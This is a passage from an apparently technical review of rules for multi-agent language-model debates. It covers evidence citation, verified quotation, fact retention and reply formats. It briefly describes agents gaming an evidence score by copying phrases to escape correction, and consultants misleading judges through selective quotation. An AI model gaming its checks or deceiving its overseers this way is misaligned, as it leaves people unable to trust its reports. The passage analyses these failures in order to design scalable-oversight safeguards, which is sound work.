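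The evidence and responsiveness scores that the software uses to decide when to correct an agent are also the ones Bo and colleagues use to judge the result. An agent that copies a phrase from its documents into an otherwise unsupported message escapes correction and improves the reported average. Anyone who builds such a feedback loop should evaluate it with a different measure, such as whether the quoted passage supports the claim.

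### Changing the models

In another set of land discussions, all three agents ran on Qwen3-8B. Evidence use was 0.14 with no rules, 0.16 with light rules and 0.10 with structured rules. The gain from light rules, which was the clearest result in the main experiment, was only 0.02 here. On the greenways question, evidence use fell from 0.11 to 0.01.

Bo and colleagues treat this run mainly as evidence that mixing models makes conversation richer, since most scores were lower than in the main experiment. The run also suggests that a rule's effect depends heavily on which model receives it. In two other runs, which kept the three models but gave them different roles, light rules raised evidence use from 0.06 to 0.42 and from 0.12 to 0.24.

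The scores for individual agents vary even more. With Llama3 as the farmer, light rules raised evidence use from 0.08 to 0.74. With Qwen3 as the conservationist, evidence use fell from 0.10 to 0.04. But Qwen3's score rose in other roles, from 0.03 to 0.31 as the community representative and from 0.13 to 0.58 as a farmer in a version with five agents. Three of those five agents were farmers who shared one set of documents, so a farmer could earn an evidence point by repeating a phrase that another farmer had just quoted.

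The scores for individual agents also appear to contain a labelling error. One set of rows is labelled with the original assignment of Qwen3 as the farmer, Llama3 as the conservationist and Mistral as the community representative. But the averages of these rows match the all-Qwen3 run on every measure, to within rounding, and don't match the main experiment. For example, responsiveness without rules averages 0.67 in these rows and 0.85 in the main table.

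The rows most likely describe the all-Qwen3 run and have the wrong model names. If the names are right, the "all-Qwen3" run was a repeat of the main experiment in which the benefit of light rules did not appear, which would be a much more serious problem. Bo and colleagues have published their code, so a rerun could show which explanation is right. Either way, a designer should test a template on the exact models and roles it is meant for.

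### Why the rules had these effects

The simplest explanation for the gain in evidence use is that the light template includes an instruction to do what the measure detects. The gain shows that small models sometimes follow this instruction, but not that a light structure makes agents reason more carefully or argue better.

Message length complicates the comparison. Agents without a template had no length limit, those with the light template had a limit of unspecified length, and those with the structured template were limited to three sentences. A longer message has more chances to contain a matching phrase, so length limits should lower the evidence score. The light template raised it anyway, which makes that result more convincing. But if its limit was above three sentences, length could explain part of why it scored higher than the structured template.

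Giving every template the same length limit would not fully solve this, because agents can use very different shares of it. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), agents in one debate format used about 85 percent of their allowance in rebuttals but only about 15 percent in closing statements. Bo and colleagues do not report message lengths. Recording them is easy and would allow a comparison between messages of similar length.

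Bo and colleagues suggest that too much structure may suppress evidence use. They also ran the land discussions with parts of the prompt removed, which lets us examine this more closely. Each cell below gives the scores for no rules, light rules and structured rules, in that order.

| Prompt contents | Rebuttal | Non-repetition | Evidence use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role, documents and transcript | 0.28 / 0.31 / 0.22 | 0.43 / 0.33 / 0.62 | 0.10 / 0.28 / 0.20 |
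| Role and documents | 0.35 / 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.72 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.05 / 0.30 / 0.44 |
| Role and transcript | 0.23 / 0.20 / 0.01 | 0.36 / 0.30 / 0.69 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

Without the transcript, agents with the structured template had no discussion to sort. Their only remaining instructions were to write at most three sentences and to prioritize citing documents, and evidence use more than doubled, from 0.20 to 0.44. The request for evidence therefore works well enough by itself. The sorting task, or simply the extra text to process, seems to make it less effective.

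The education discussions partly support this. Removing the transcript raised evidence use from 0.20 to 0.31 with the structured template, but it raised it more with the light template, from 0.30 to 0.55. The transcript therefore reduces agents' use of the documents even when they don't have to sort it. A designer who needs agents to use evidence could try showing them less of the discussion before rewriting the rules.

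Repetition also comes mainly from the transcript. Without it, non-repetition rose to at least 0.72 under every rule, and agents using the light template were no longer more repetitive than agents without a template. Agents apparently tend to repeat their last answer when they can see it and have to answer the same question every round. Chu, Chen and Nakayama, in *Exploring and Controlling Diversity in LLM-Agent Conversation*, likewise found that agents produce more varied dialogue when their prompts contain less context. They propose removing parts of the prompt according to how much attention the model pays to them. Debates limit how much can be removed, because agents need to see the discussion to respond to it.

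In the table, agents that couldn't see the discussion scored higher on rebuttal than agents that could, even though they couldn't have been answering anyone. A farmer and a conservationist who each state their own position will often contradict each other by accident, and the judge model counts this as rebuttal. In the land discussions, about a third of messages earned a rebuttal point this way, so a rate of 0.28 with the full prompt isn't evidence that agents were engaging with one another's claims.

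The structured template made no difference to rebuttal when the land agents couldn't see the transcript. When they had their roles and the transcript but no documents, it lowered rebuttal from 0.23 to 0.01. One of the template's four categories is opportunities for cooperation, and an agent that has just listed some may be inclined to write a conciliatory message. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the education discussions both templates lowered rebuttal even without the transcript, from 0.46 to 0.34 with light rules and to 0.30 with structured rules. Both templates limit length, and an agent writing a short message may state its own view and leave out its objections to others' views.

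To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to change one part of a template at a time. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) does this for a different protocol, comparing the full version with unstructured debate and with four versions that each lack one element, such as the agents' specialised roles or the labelled message types. For greenways, the variants could be a sentence limit alone, a request for evidence alone, and the structured template with and without its cooperation category.

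If structured rules really lower rebuttal from 0.28 to 0.22, such a test would need about 110 discussions per rule to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, assuming a design effect of 4. Bo and colleagues had 25 in each scenario. The extra discussions should cover new questions where possible, because Miller shows that repeating a question reduces only the random variation in its answers, not the chance that the chosen questions are unusual.

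### What the experiment did not test

Bo and colleagues didn't check whether the extra evidence under light rules supported the agents' claims or improved their conclusions. They also didn't test resistance to manipulation, since no agent was instructed to mislead the others.

The results for this template may not carry over to other structured formats. The format in *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), for example, requires agents to take a stance on a specific claim by another agent and support any disagreement with a counter-argument, which is nearly the opposite of asking them to look for cooperation.

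All the agents ran on models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are much smaller and less capable than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model might follow the light template in nearly every message, which would make the gain in evidence much larger. Or it might cite its documents without being told to, which would leave the template little to improve. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) found that the effect of discussion structure depended strongly on the model. Agents running on o3-high, a reasoning model, got average creativity ratings between 0.322 and 0.345 with all five structures tested, and only one structure improved slightly on no discussion. Creativity is a different goal from evidence use, but this result suggests that templates tuned on small models will need retesting on large ones.

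## Writing rules for evidence

The simplest evidence rule is that an agent should support what it writes. A stricter one requires the agent to name a source for every claim. Software can then check each quotation against its source. The strictest rule excludes an argument from the discussion unless its evidence scores above a threshold.

### Asking for evidence and naming sources

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, asking for one or two pieces of evidence made agents use it two or three times as often, but the measure could not show whether the documents supported the claims. The 2025 edition of Touché, an annual set of shared tasks for argumentation software, addressed that question. Organizers invited teams to build systems that use a database of about 300,000 arguments to argue against a simulated user. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) lists four yes-or-no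 criteria for the responses. A response meets the Quality criterion if it can be deduced from the arguments the system retrieved.

*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) describes an entry that used six leading models of the time. The prompt gave each model ten retrieved arguments and told it to argue strictly from them, in at most 60 words and without specific citations. Depending on the model, only 2 to 31 percent of responses met the Quality criterion. The organisers' baseline, which repeated the best-matching claim from the database, always met it. But only 32 percent of the baseline's responses fitted the conversation and opposed the user, compared with 74 to 94 percent for the six models.

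Telling models to stick to the evidence therefore did little to stop them from going beyond it when they paraphrased it. How often they did so is less certain, because the annotators did not always judge the criteria separately. For example, in a debate about whether the Earth is flat, GPT-4.1 argued the user's own side, and the annotators failed its response on all four criteria for that reason. The team also didn't test the same prompt with citations, so the results don't show how much naming sources would have helped.

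Model judges were bad at detecting missing support. The same six models scored the responses, and their scores mostly agreed, but the best F1 score on Quality was only 0.29, below the 0.38 that a judge would get by passing every response. F1 combines the share of passes that were correct with the share of good responses that passed.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o agents received reference sources and had to cite them while arguing about whether claims about COVID-19 were true. The judges were 68 people, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent in debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent in consultancies.

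Citations did little to protect a judge who heard only one side. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3 percent of the time. Agents cited sources both in debates and as lone consultants, so the advantage of debate must come from something else, most likely the opponent. Rahman and colleagues did not report debates without citations, so their results don't show what the citation rule itself adds.

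### How verified quotation developed

A citation still leaves the reader to look up the source. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues removed part of that work by letting debaters show the judge passages that were certain to be genuine. They ran most of the experiment with people in every role. Nineteen people at New York University, twelve of them from its debate team, took turns as debaters and judges between February and August 2023. Two debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge had not seen, and defended opposite answers to a question about it. Each debate went through these steps:

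1. The judge read the question and stated how likely each answer seemed.
2. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. A statement could have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation.
3. The software highlighted the quotations in yellow, so the judge knew that those words really were in the story.
4. The judge asked questions or commented, updated the probabilities, and either ended the debate or paid a small penalty for another round.

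The judge's score was:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Without a penalty, a judge could have continued until the debaters had revealed the whole story. With these limits, one round could reveal at most 1.8 percent of an average story. A lone consultant had twice the space, to keep the two protocols comparable.

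Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and only 74 percent of consultancies, although consultants quoted more, at about 402 characters per round compared with 362 for the two debaters together. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants had to rely on quotations because nobody trusted their claims, whereas in a debate a claim gains credibility if the opponent cannot refute it.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer helped. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much as people did, and 35 percent of what it quoted in debates was material it had already used, compared with 3 percent for people. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, which made consultancy easier to judge.

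In 2024, Khan and colleagues automated the procedure with stronger debaters. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote sixteen candidate arguments, and a model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive one. They also prompted debaters to point out when an opponent offered no quotations. This table compares the results.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
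| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 76% | 54% |

Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotations mattered, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote, lower when they could both quote and argue, and lowest when they could only argue. Letting debaters argue in their own words helped whoever was defending the wrong answer. The researchers still allowed it, because people find it unnatural to follow a debate through quotations alone.

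Designers can close two gaps in the checking program. It examined only the quotations that a debater had marked, so invented text that the debater left unmarked got no label. Model judges also sometimes believed quotations labelled "unverified", even though the prompt told them not to. When a quotation fails the check, sending the message back for correction or deleting the quotation is safer than leaving it in with a warning.

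### When the judge can see the source

A verified quotation is valuable to a judge who has not read the story and has no other way to get that information, but a judge who has read it can work out the answer without the debaters. Khan and colleagues found no general benefit from debate when nothing was hidden from the judge. When GPT-4 both debated and judged questions from ten standard tests, the judge did worse on nine of them than the best method that used a single model without debate. Pairing GPT-4 debaters with a weaker judge, Claude 2, did not help either.

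Later results are mixed. Elasky and colleagues used coding and logic problems, where the judge lacked skill rather than information. Debate beat consultancy in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, judges checked much less themselves once a critic joined.

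The greenways discussion is closer to the story experiments because each agent has its own documents. When the farmer agent quotes a report on dog attacks, the other agents can't know what else the report contains. Verified quotations should therefore be useful, although nobody has tested them in that setting.

### True quotations that mislead

An exact quotation can fail to support the claim beside it, as often happened in Zhang and colleagues' medical answers. A quotation that does support the claim can still mislead if the agent has left out a passage that is evidence against the claim.

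Omission was the main cause of error when judges heard only one side. Khan and colleagues read every transcript that led a human judge to the wrong answer. In 74 percent of the wrong decisions after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted passages that seemed to support them and avoided those that would have proved them wrong. The judge's questions often did not help, because a consultant with no more evidence to show looks the same as one who is hiding some. Michael and colleagues attributed 52 percent of consultancy errors to the same problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

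An opponent can supply the missing passage, but has to find it first. In 67 percent of the wrong decisions after a debate, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations badly, often overlooking a decisive one. In 26 percent, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. A quotation rule favours claims that fit into a sentence or two of source text. A debater can easily quote "Fencing halved dog attacks" but not "none of these reports considered lambing season", even if the second claim is true and more important.

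Both debaters in these experiments had read the whole story. In Bo and colleagues' set-up, the conservationist agent can't search the farmer agent's documents, so it can't expose a selective quotation. Verifying quotations without sharing the documents would confirm that the quoted words are genuine but leave debaters unable to catch omissions.

### Admitting only evidence above a score

MACI, the system in Chang and Chang's *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), puts a filter between the agents and the discussion, and controls the quality of evidence separately from how combative the agents are. Bo and colleagues' results suggest this separation could be useful, since making agents state their stance first raised rebuttal but halved evidence use.

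In each round, two agents give their probabilities for the possible answers, argue for them and cite passages. A moderator program then scores every argument in two ways. For the evidence score, it averages the embeddings of the cited passages and takes the cosine between this average and a reference embedding for the task. For the argument score, a model from a different family from the agents rates the logic, support and depth of reasoning between 0 and 1. An argument enters the discussion only if

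evidence score ≥ 0.50 and argument score ≥ 0.30.

When further rounds stop reducing the uncertainty about the answer, the program raises both thresholds from these starting values and lowers a separate number that sets the agents' tone. The program prompts them to challenge each other aggressively at 0.9 and to build on points of agreement at 0.5. The discussion ends once the evidence score is high enough and neither the uncertainty nor the disagreement between the agents is falling much.

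Chang and Chang tested this on 1,500 medical cases in which models had to name a disease from a list of symptoms. The full system was right 77.8 percent of the time, compared with 74.1 percent for a debate with a fixed adversarial style and 73.9 percent for a majority vote of twenty answers. Accuracy fell to 72.6 percent without the evidence threshold, to 73.9 percent with the tone fixed at combative, and to 71.8 percent with the tone fixed at cooperative. Both controls seem to matter, but the evidence score also helps decide when to stop, so removing the threshold may also have changed how long the debates ran. Each case used an average of 18,400 tokens, 2.7 times as many as a single model used.

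The evidence score has a serious weakness in policy debates. Embeddings separate support from opposition so poorly that an agent that cited a passage in support of a claim it contradicts would probably still get a good evidence score. The argument score might detect the mistake, but the Touché results are a reason not to count on it. A score threshold is better suited to filtering out irrelevant passages than to checking whether a passage supports a claim.

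MACI is also meant for questions with at least twenty possible answers. Chang and Chang write that majority voting is usually enough when there are five or fewer, and the greenways question has three. A designer would also have to choose a reference embedding, even though people disagree about what is relevant to the question. If the embedding came from farming documents, the threshold might exclude evidence about pedestrian safety.

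### Facts that drop out of the discussion

These rules all apply when an agent introduces evidence, but they don't ensure that anyone still considers it at the end of the discussion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu et al., 2026) tracked individual facts through discussions of 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories. GPT-5 split the background of each case into short, checkable statements and marked a statement as critical if leaving it out could change how someone interprets or judges the issue. Human annotators agreed with these labels about 77 percent of the time, so the line between critical and minor facts is approximate.

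Each agent received some of the facts and an initial answer of yes or no. The agents then discussed the case for three rounds. In one arrangement every agent read all the others, and in the other two, messages passed along a chain or a branching tree. After each round, a judge model listed the facts and the stance in every agent's latest message. Wan and colleagues compared these with the facts the agents had at the start, using the Jaccard index:

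retention = facts in both lists ÷ facts in either list

They calculated this for each agent and for the group, pooling all the agents' facts. The agent scores exaggerate the loss. An agent that starts with five facts, keeps them all and picks up five more from others scores only 0.5, because the new facts increase the denominator. The group scores don't have this problem and are easier to interpret.

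For diversity of stance, they used entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log(p)

Here p is the share of agents holding each stance. With logarithms to base 2, an even split gives 1, a three-to-one split gives about 0.81 and a unanimous group gives 0.

Before the discussion, the agents' statements contained nearly all the critical facts. By the third round, the group's retention of these facts had fallen by 22 to 72 percent, depending on the models, the type of case and the arrangement. In GPT-4.1's discussions, entropy also fell from round to round, so the agents agreed more while mentioning fewer of the relevant facts. The table shows the group's retention of critical facts in the news discussions. The first three rows are for groups in which every agent read all the others.

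| Agents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| All Gemini 3 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| All Qwen 3.5 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| One of each | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Some of this loss would have happened without discussion, since a model asked to restate its view several times tends to shorten it. To measure that effect, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 agents write three rounds without reading one another. These agents lost 19.2 percent of the critical news facts, compared with 67.8 percent in a full discussion, so most of the loss came from the agents' exchange.

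A fact counts as lost if nobody mentions it in the latest round, even if it is still in the transcript. This definition is too strict for some purposes, and it conflicts with any rule against repetition. For example, an agent that follows an instruction to use new quotations in every message will score badly on retention. The loss matters most in the final messages, because a reader or a voting procedure is likely to use those.

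The facts left in the group's final messages tended to be the more general ones. GPT-5 judged that these facts would give a misleading picture in 64.5 percent of the moral dilemmas and 58.4 percent of the news stories. A separate test used dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The group's final judgement was wrong in 19.2 percent of these cases. The omission of facts may not explain all of these errors, since the agents also started with partial information and assigned stances.

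Wan and colleagues found that prompting agents to be stubborn kept their stances more diverse but made little difference to how many facts survived, so a rule that prevents early agreement can't be relied on to preserve evidence. They also mixed models from different companies and concluded that this slows the loss of facts. However, the result may simply reflect a rough average of the three models, since the mixed group kept more facts than GPT-4.1 alone but fewer than either Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 alone. Choosing a model that keeps more facts would have worked better than mixing. They also proposed a shared list of evidence that agents must consult before they agree, but did not test it.

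### An evidence rule for the greenways debate

For the greenways debate, quotation checking is probably worth the effort and a score threshold is not. The following instruction, which would go into every agent's prompt, tries to deal with selective quotation and weak support as well as invented sources:

> Make one factual claim in each message. Under it, copy one or two sentences from the documents that support the whole claim, including any number, place or condition in it, and give the document's number. If a passage you have been given counts against your claim, quote that too. If no document supports the claim, write "no source" and present the claim as your opinion.

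The rule needs two changes to the software. All three agents should be able to search all the documents, so the conservationist agent can look up what the farmer agent left out. The program should also keep a list of every verified quotation with the claim it supports, and show it to the agents before the last round. In that round, each agent has to say which items affect its answer and give a reason for setting aside any others. This is a version of the shared list that Wan and colleagues propose, so it should be treated as an experiment.

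Suppose the farmer agent writes, "Paths bring dog attacks," and quotes a sentence from a report saying that attacks rose in the year a path opened. The next sentence says that attacks halved after the farmer fenced the route. The quotation is exact and supports the claim, so a program that only matches text would accept it. Under this rule, the farmer agent should quote both sentences. If it leaves out the second, the other agents can find it in the report.

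A designer can check whether agents follow the rule in four steps:

1. **Exact wording.** Software searches the numbered document for each quotation and sends the message back once if it finds no match. It should also look for quotation marks elsewhere in the message, to catch quotations that the agent has not sourced.
2. **Support.** A judge model decides whether the quotation, and then the whole passage, supports the claim. A format that puts the claim, its grounds and the agent's stance in separate fields makes this easier.
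3. **Omission.** The judge model reads all the passages that were in the agent's prompt and reports any that count against the claim and that the agent did not quote.
4. **Retention.** Before the first run, a person lists the fifteen or twenty facts in the documents that matter most to the decision. After the last round, the designer counts how many appear in the final messages, and compares this with a run in which the agents write without seeing one another.

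The second and third steps would need at most ninety calls to the judge model for a thirty-message discussion. Since model judges did so badly on support in the Touché competition, a person should label a sample of the same messages before anyone relies on the results.

Small models may often fail the first step by changing a word or two as they copy. In that case, the software can number the sentences in each passage, have the agent give only a number, and insert the matching sentence. This prevents misquotation, but the agent can still choose a sentence that doesn't support its claim.

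The documents should be the original reports. Bo and colleagues used summaries, but a perfect match with a summary proves only that the agent copied the summary correctly.

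## Writing rules for answering the other side

An agent can quote its sources accurately and still ignore what the other agents have written, even when their messages are in its prompt. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) reports that agents can see one another's answers and still leave specific errors unaddressed. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), researchers reviewed 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65 to agents reinforcing one another's mistaken assumptions.

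The simplest remedy is to make agents name whom they are answering. One prompt in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026) instructs an agent to respond only to those who spoke in the last round, and to begin with "Response to" and a name. Software can check this easily, but an agent can name a speaker without addressing any of that speaker's claims. Also, if everyone ignores a point for one round, agents can no longer respond to it.

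### Claim, ground and stance

In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang propose a stricter rule for medical questions, the Grounded Debate Protocol. Agents first answer alone, writing each step of their reasoning as a claim and a ground. A claim is a single assertion that could be false, and a ground is a named fact, mechanism or guideline that supports it.

The agents then read one another's answers and write a second message that adds a stance. Each agent must agree with, disagree with or extend a specific claim by another agent, and justify this in one sentence. If it disagrees, it must give a counter-ground. It may change its answer only if it finds a factual error in its own reasoning or another agent offers a more compelling ground. All these instructions go in the prompt, so the protocol needs no extra model calls, and messages are only about 9 percent longer.

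Requiring a counter-ground discourages empty objections, but it also shifts the burden of proof to the agent that objects. Suppose the conservationist agent claims that every serious expert supports greenways. The farmer agent probably has no document that shows otherwise, so it can't disagree, even though the claim is unsupported. The debate system in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* avoids this problem by letting an agent answer a claim with "why." The claimant then has to give reasons or withdraw the claim. A designer who borrows Wang and Yang's format should add a similar option.

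### Agreeing for the same reasons

Wang and Yang asked whether agents that agree on an answer also agree on the reasoning behind it. In their opening example, three agents all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat, so a vote would be unanimous, even though they give incompatible accounts of how the drug works.

Their alignment score covers only the agents that gave the majority answer. Software splits each agent's reasoning into steps and compares every step with every step of another agent:

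step score = −1 if the probability of a contradiction is above 0.7, otherwise the embedding cosine

The software keeps each step's highest score, averages these scores in both directions and over all pairs of agents, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Using the highest score makes the measure lenient, since the formula as written counts a step as contradicted only if it contradicts every step in the other agent's reasoning.

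In the main experiment, three agents running on Qwen 2.5 72B answered 500 four-option questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, and 499 questions with three to ten options from MedThink-Bench. Wang and Yang compared their protocol with ordinary debate and with a vote among agents that never saw one another's answers. They repeated the comparison with Llama 3.3 70B on 100 MedThink-Bench questions. The table shows the two parts of the score for Qwen, which are how similar the agents' steps were and how many matched steps contradicted each other.

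| Protocol | MedQA similarity | MedQA contradictions | MedThink similarity | MedThink contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before exchange | 0.801 | 10.4% | 0.801 | 14.4% |
| Ordinary, after exchange | 0.787 | 3.5% | 0.769 | 5.4% |
| Grounded, before exchange | 0.835 | 11.7% | 0.836 | 13.7% |
| Grounded, after exchange | 0.912 | 9.8% | 0.914 | 12.7% |

In ordinary debate, visible contradictions fell by about two thirds while the agents' reasoning became slightly less similar. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. Under their grounded protocol, similarity rose and contradictions fell only a little. After the exchange, agents using the protocol had higher alignment scores than the ordinary agents, with a Cohen's d of 1.43 on MedQA, 1.62 on MedThink-Bench and 1.99 with Llama. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and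 a value above 0.8 is usually considered large.

The evidence that ordinary debate makes reasoning diverge is weaker. Compared with independent voting, debate lowered alignment by d = 0.30 on MedThink-Bench and 1.32 with Llama, but by only 0.08 on MedQA, where the interval included zero. The fall in contradictions is also uncertain. After ordinary debate, no two agents agreed on 14 to 15 percent of the questions, and the score excluded them. If all the excluded questions were full of contradictions, which is an extreme assumption, the contradiction rate would be higher than under independent voting. So many split results are odd, because only 0.4 percent of MedQA questions had no majority before the agents read one another's answers. The software may have failed to parse some of the later answers, which is worth checking.

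The prompts also differed in the second round. The ordinary agents saw the other answers and were told to provide their own, but they weren't asked for reasons again. The grounded agents had to give claims and grounds again, and were warned not to change their answer just because others disagreed. Some of the vagueness in ordinary debate may therefore come from a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. The comparison would be fairer if both groups were asked for reasons in both rounds and given the same warning.

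### Similar wording or similar reasoning

Part of the improvement came before the agents read anything the others had written. On MedQA, the claim-and-ground format alone raised alignment by d = 0.62 over independent voting, and the second round raised it by a further 1.51. Wang and Yang credit the larger gain to the stance statements. But the second round also let agents read one another's claims and told them when they could change their answers, so 1.51 measures the combined effect of these changes.

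The gain could also come from repeated wording. An agent that takes a stance on a claim usually restates it in the other agent's words, which moves its embedding closer to the other agent's whether or not the two reason alike. Wang and Yang tested a related objection by deleting the labels "claim", "ground" and "stance" from the messages and scoring them again. The effect shrank by only 6 to 10 percent, so the labels explain little of it, but the messages still contained the restated claims. A stronger test would delete every sentence about another agent's claim and score what remained.

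Human ratings give the alignment score little support. Three medically trained annotators rated how well the reasoning matched in 50 pairs of answers, without knowing which protocol had produced them. They agreed closely with one another, but their average ratings correlated at only 0.26 with the alignment score. The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.50, so there may be no relationship. Wang and Yang reply that all 50 pairs scored between 0.76 and 0.98, and that such a narrow range limits any correlation.

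That is a fair point, but another of their checks is harder to dismiss. In 30 pairs of agents that had reached different answers, GPT-4o rated the match at 2 or 3 out of 5, while the alignment score was still between 0.83 and 0.95. The score seems to reflect mostly shared medical vocabulary. When agents agreed on the answer, GPT-4o rated the grounded agents' reasoning 4.86 on average, compared with 4.50 for ordinary debate. This is better evidence of a real improvement, though the difference is small and comes from the same 50 pairs.

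MedThink-Bench also lists the reasoning steps that medical experts consider necessary. Independent agents, which didn't talk to one another, covered 88.8 percent of them, grounded agents 85.6 percent after their exchange, and ordinary debaters 80.2 percent. The protocol therefore avoided most, but not all, of the loss from ordinary debate.

Accuracy was lower with the protocol than with independent voting in all three comparisons: it fell from 83.8 to 81.4 percent on MedQA, from 41.5 to 39.1 percent on MedThink-Bench and from 49.0 to 43.0 percent with Llama. None of these drops was statistically significant, but the results give no reason to adopt this format to get more right answers.

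The format is more useful for auditing a discussion, where a reviewer wants to see any contradictions. Wang and Yang examined the 50 correct answers with the lowest alignment under each protocol. Agents relied on contradictory facts in 2 of the MedQA cases after ordinary debate and in 12 after debate using the format. On MedThink-Bench, the count rose from 1 to 15. They think explicit claims exposed contradictions that were hidden by vague prose.

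### What agents can see when they reply

An agent can answer only the messages it has seen. Zargari Marandi compared three visibility rules in two-round debates about how world events would affect US inflation:

- **Same round.** Agents write one after another and see only messages from the current round.
- **Previous round.** Agents see every message from the round before, but none from the current one.
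- **Ranked.** Agents see the previous round. A judge model scores their first messages, makes the better-scoring agents more likely to write early in the second round, and silences the lowest-scoring one.

The peer-reference rate is the share of messages that name another agent and contain "agree", "disagree", "challenge" or "support". It counts polite agreement as well as rebuttal. For consensus, Zargari Marandi used the variance of the agents' numerical forecasts:

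consensus formation = 1 − (variance in the last round ÷ variance in the first round)

Negative results count as zero.

| Visibility rule | Peer-reference rate | Consensus formation |
|---|---|---|
| Same round | 0.320 | 0.434 |
| Previous round | 0.282 | 0.359 |
| Ranked | 0.256 | 0.647 |
| No messages visible | – | 0.325 |

Agents referred to one another significantly more often under the same-round rule than under the ranked rule. The previous-round rule fell between them and did not differ significantly from either the same-round rule (p = 0.069) or the ranked rule (p = 0.051). The ranked rule produced significantly more consensus than any of the others. Zargari Marandi concludes that designers have to trade off interaction against convergence.

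The peer-reference rates partly depend on how many messages could refer to a peer at all. Under the same-round rule, the first agent in each round sees nothing from the others, so only four of six messages can refer to a peer. The share is three of six under the previous-round rule and two of five under the ranked rule. Dividing the rates by these shares reverses the order of the rules. When agents could refer to a peer, they did so in about 48 percent of messages under the same-round rule, 56 percent under the previous-round rule and 64 percent under the ranked rule. Seeing the current round gave agents more chances to respond to a peer, but it doesn't appear to have made them more likely to do so when they had the chance.

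The consensus figures need similar care. Agents that never saw one another still scored 0.325, because forecasts that happen to move closer raise the average, while those that move apart count as zero. Neither the same-round nor the previous-round rule scored significantly higher. The ranked rule did, but it also removed an agent from the second round. If that agent's forecast was far from the others, removing it would lower the variance even if no agent was persuaded.

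None of the three rules let agents see both the current and the previous round. For the greenways discussion, showing both would give every agent something to answer from the second round on. The speaking order should change each round so that the same agent doesn't always speak last.

### Labelled moves

A designer can go further and limit the kinds of reply an agent may make. In *From Debate to Deliberation*, Prakash has four agents label each message as one of 14 moves, such as propose, challenge, ask, ground or update. Some moves call for particular replies. For example, an agent that is challenged is expected to defend its idea, refine it, update its view or concede. If a message doesn't fit the format, the software rejects it and prompts the agent again. The system also gives agents different roles, keeps a shared list of unresolved disagreements and follows a fixed procedure for reaching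 a decision.

Prakash tested the system on 45 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A stronger Gemini model rated the results out of 10.

| Method | Quality | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 8.84 | 3,809 |
| Four answers, judge picks one | 8.78 | 31,987 |
| Labelled moves | 8.24 | 237,565 |
| Free debate | 7.75 | 9,458 |

When five routine tasks are excluded, labelled moves scored 0.95 points higher than free debate, with an interval from 0.41 to 1.54. But more than 60 percent of that advantage comes from ten software design tasks on which free debate did exceptionally badly. Rules for replying should help most on the five tasks chosen because reasonable experts would disagree, but there free debate scored 8.24 and labelled moves 8.15. A single agent beat the full system by 0.60 points overall, using about 1/62 of the tokens. The single agent also raised more objections per task,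 7.3 compared with 3.8.

The system's one clear success was on five tasks where each perspective held only part of the necessary information. It scored 9.56 on these and the single agent scored 9.25, a small but significant difference. The greenways agents are in a similar position because they have separate documents. However, the labels may not be the reason for this success. When Prakash removed them and kept the rest of the system, the average score on 25 tasks was 8.32, not significantly different from the full system's 8.24.

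Agents usually label their replies correctly. Qian had an outside model rate the level of agreement in replies without seeing their labels, and its rating matched the label in 82 to 92 percent of cases. Labels were less reliable for mild agreement, where the outside model read 19 to 28 percent of "leaning agree" replies as strong agreement. A choice between agreeing and disagreeing is therefore safer than a scale with several degrees.

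Agents can also engage with one another without labels. In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, each agent gives the others one-to-one advice in free prose before they revise their answers, which improved two existing debate methods. This requires extra messages, but the result suggests that directing a reply at one agent's reasoning matters more than labeling the reply.

### Rebuttals against picking the best answer

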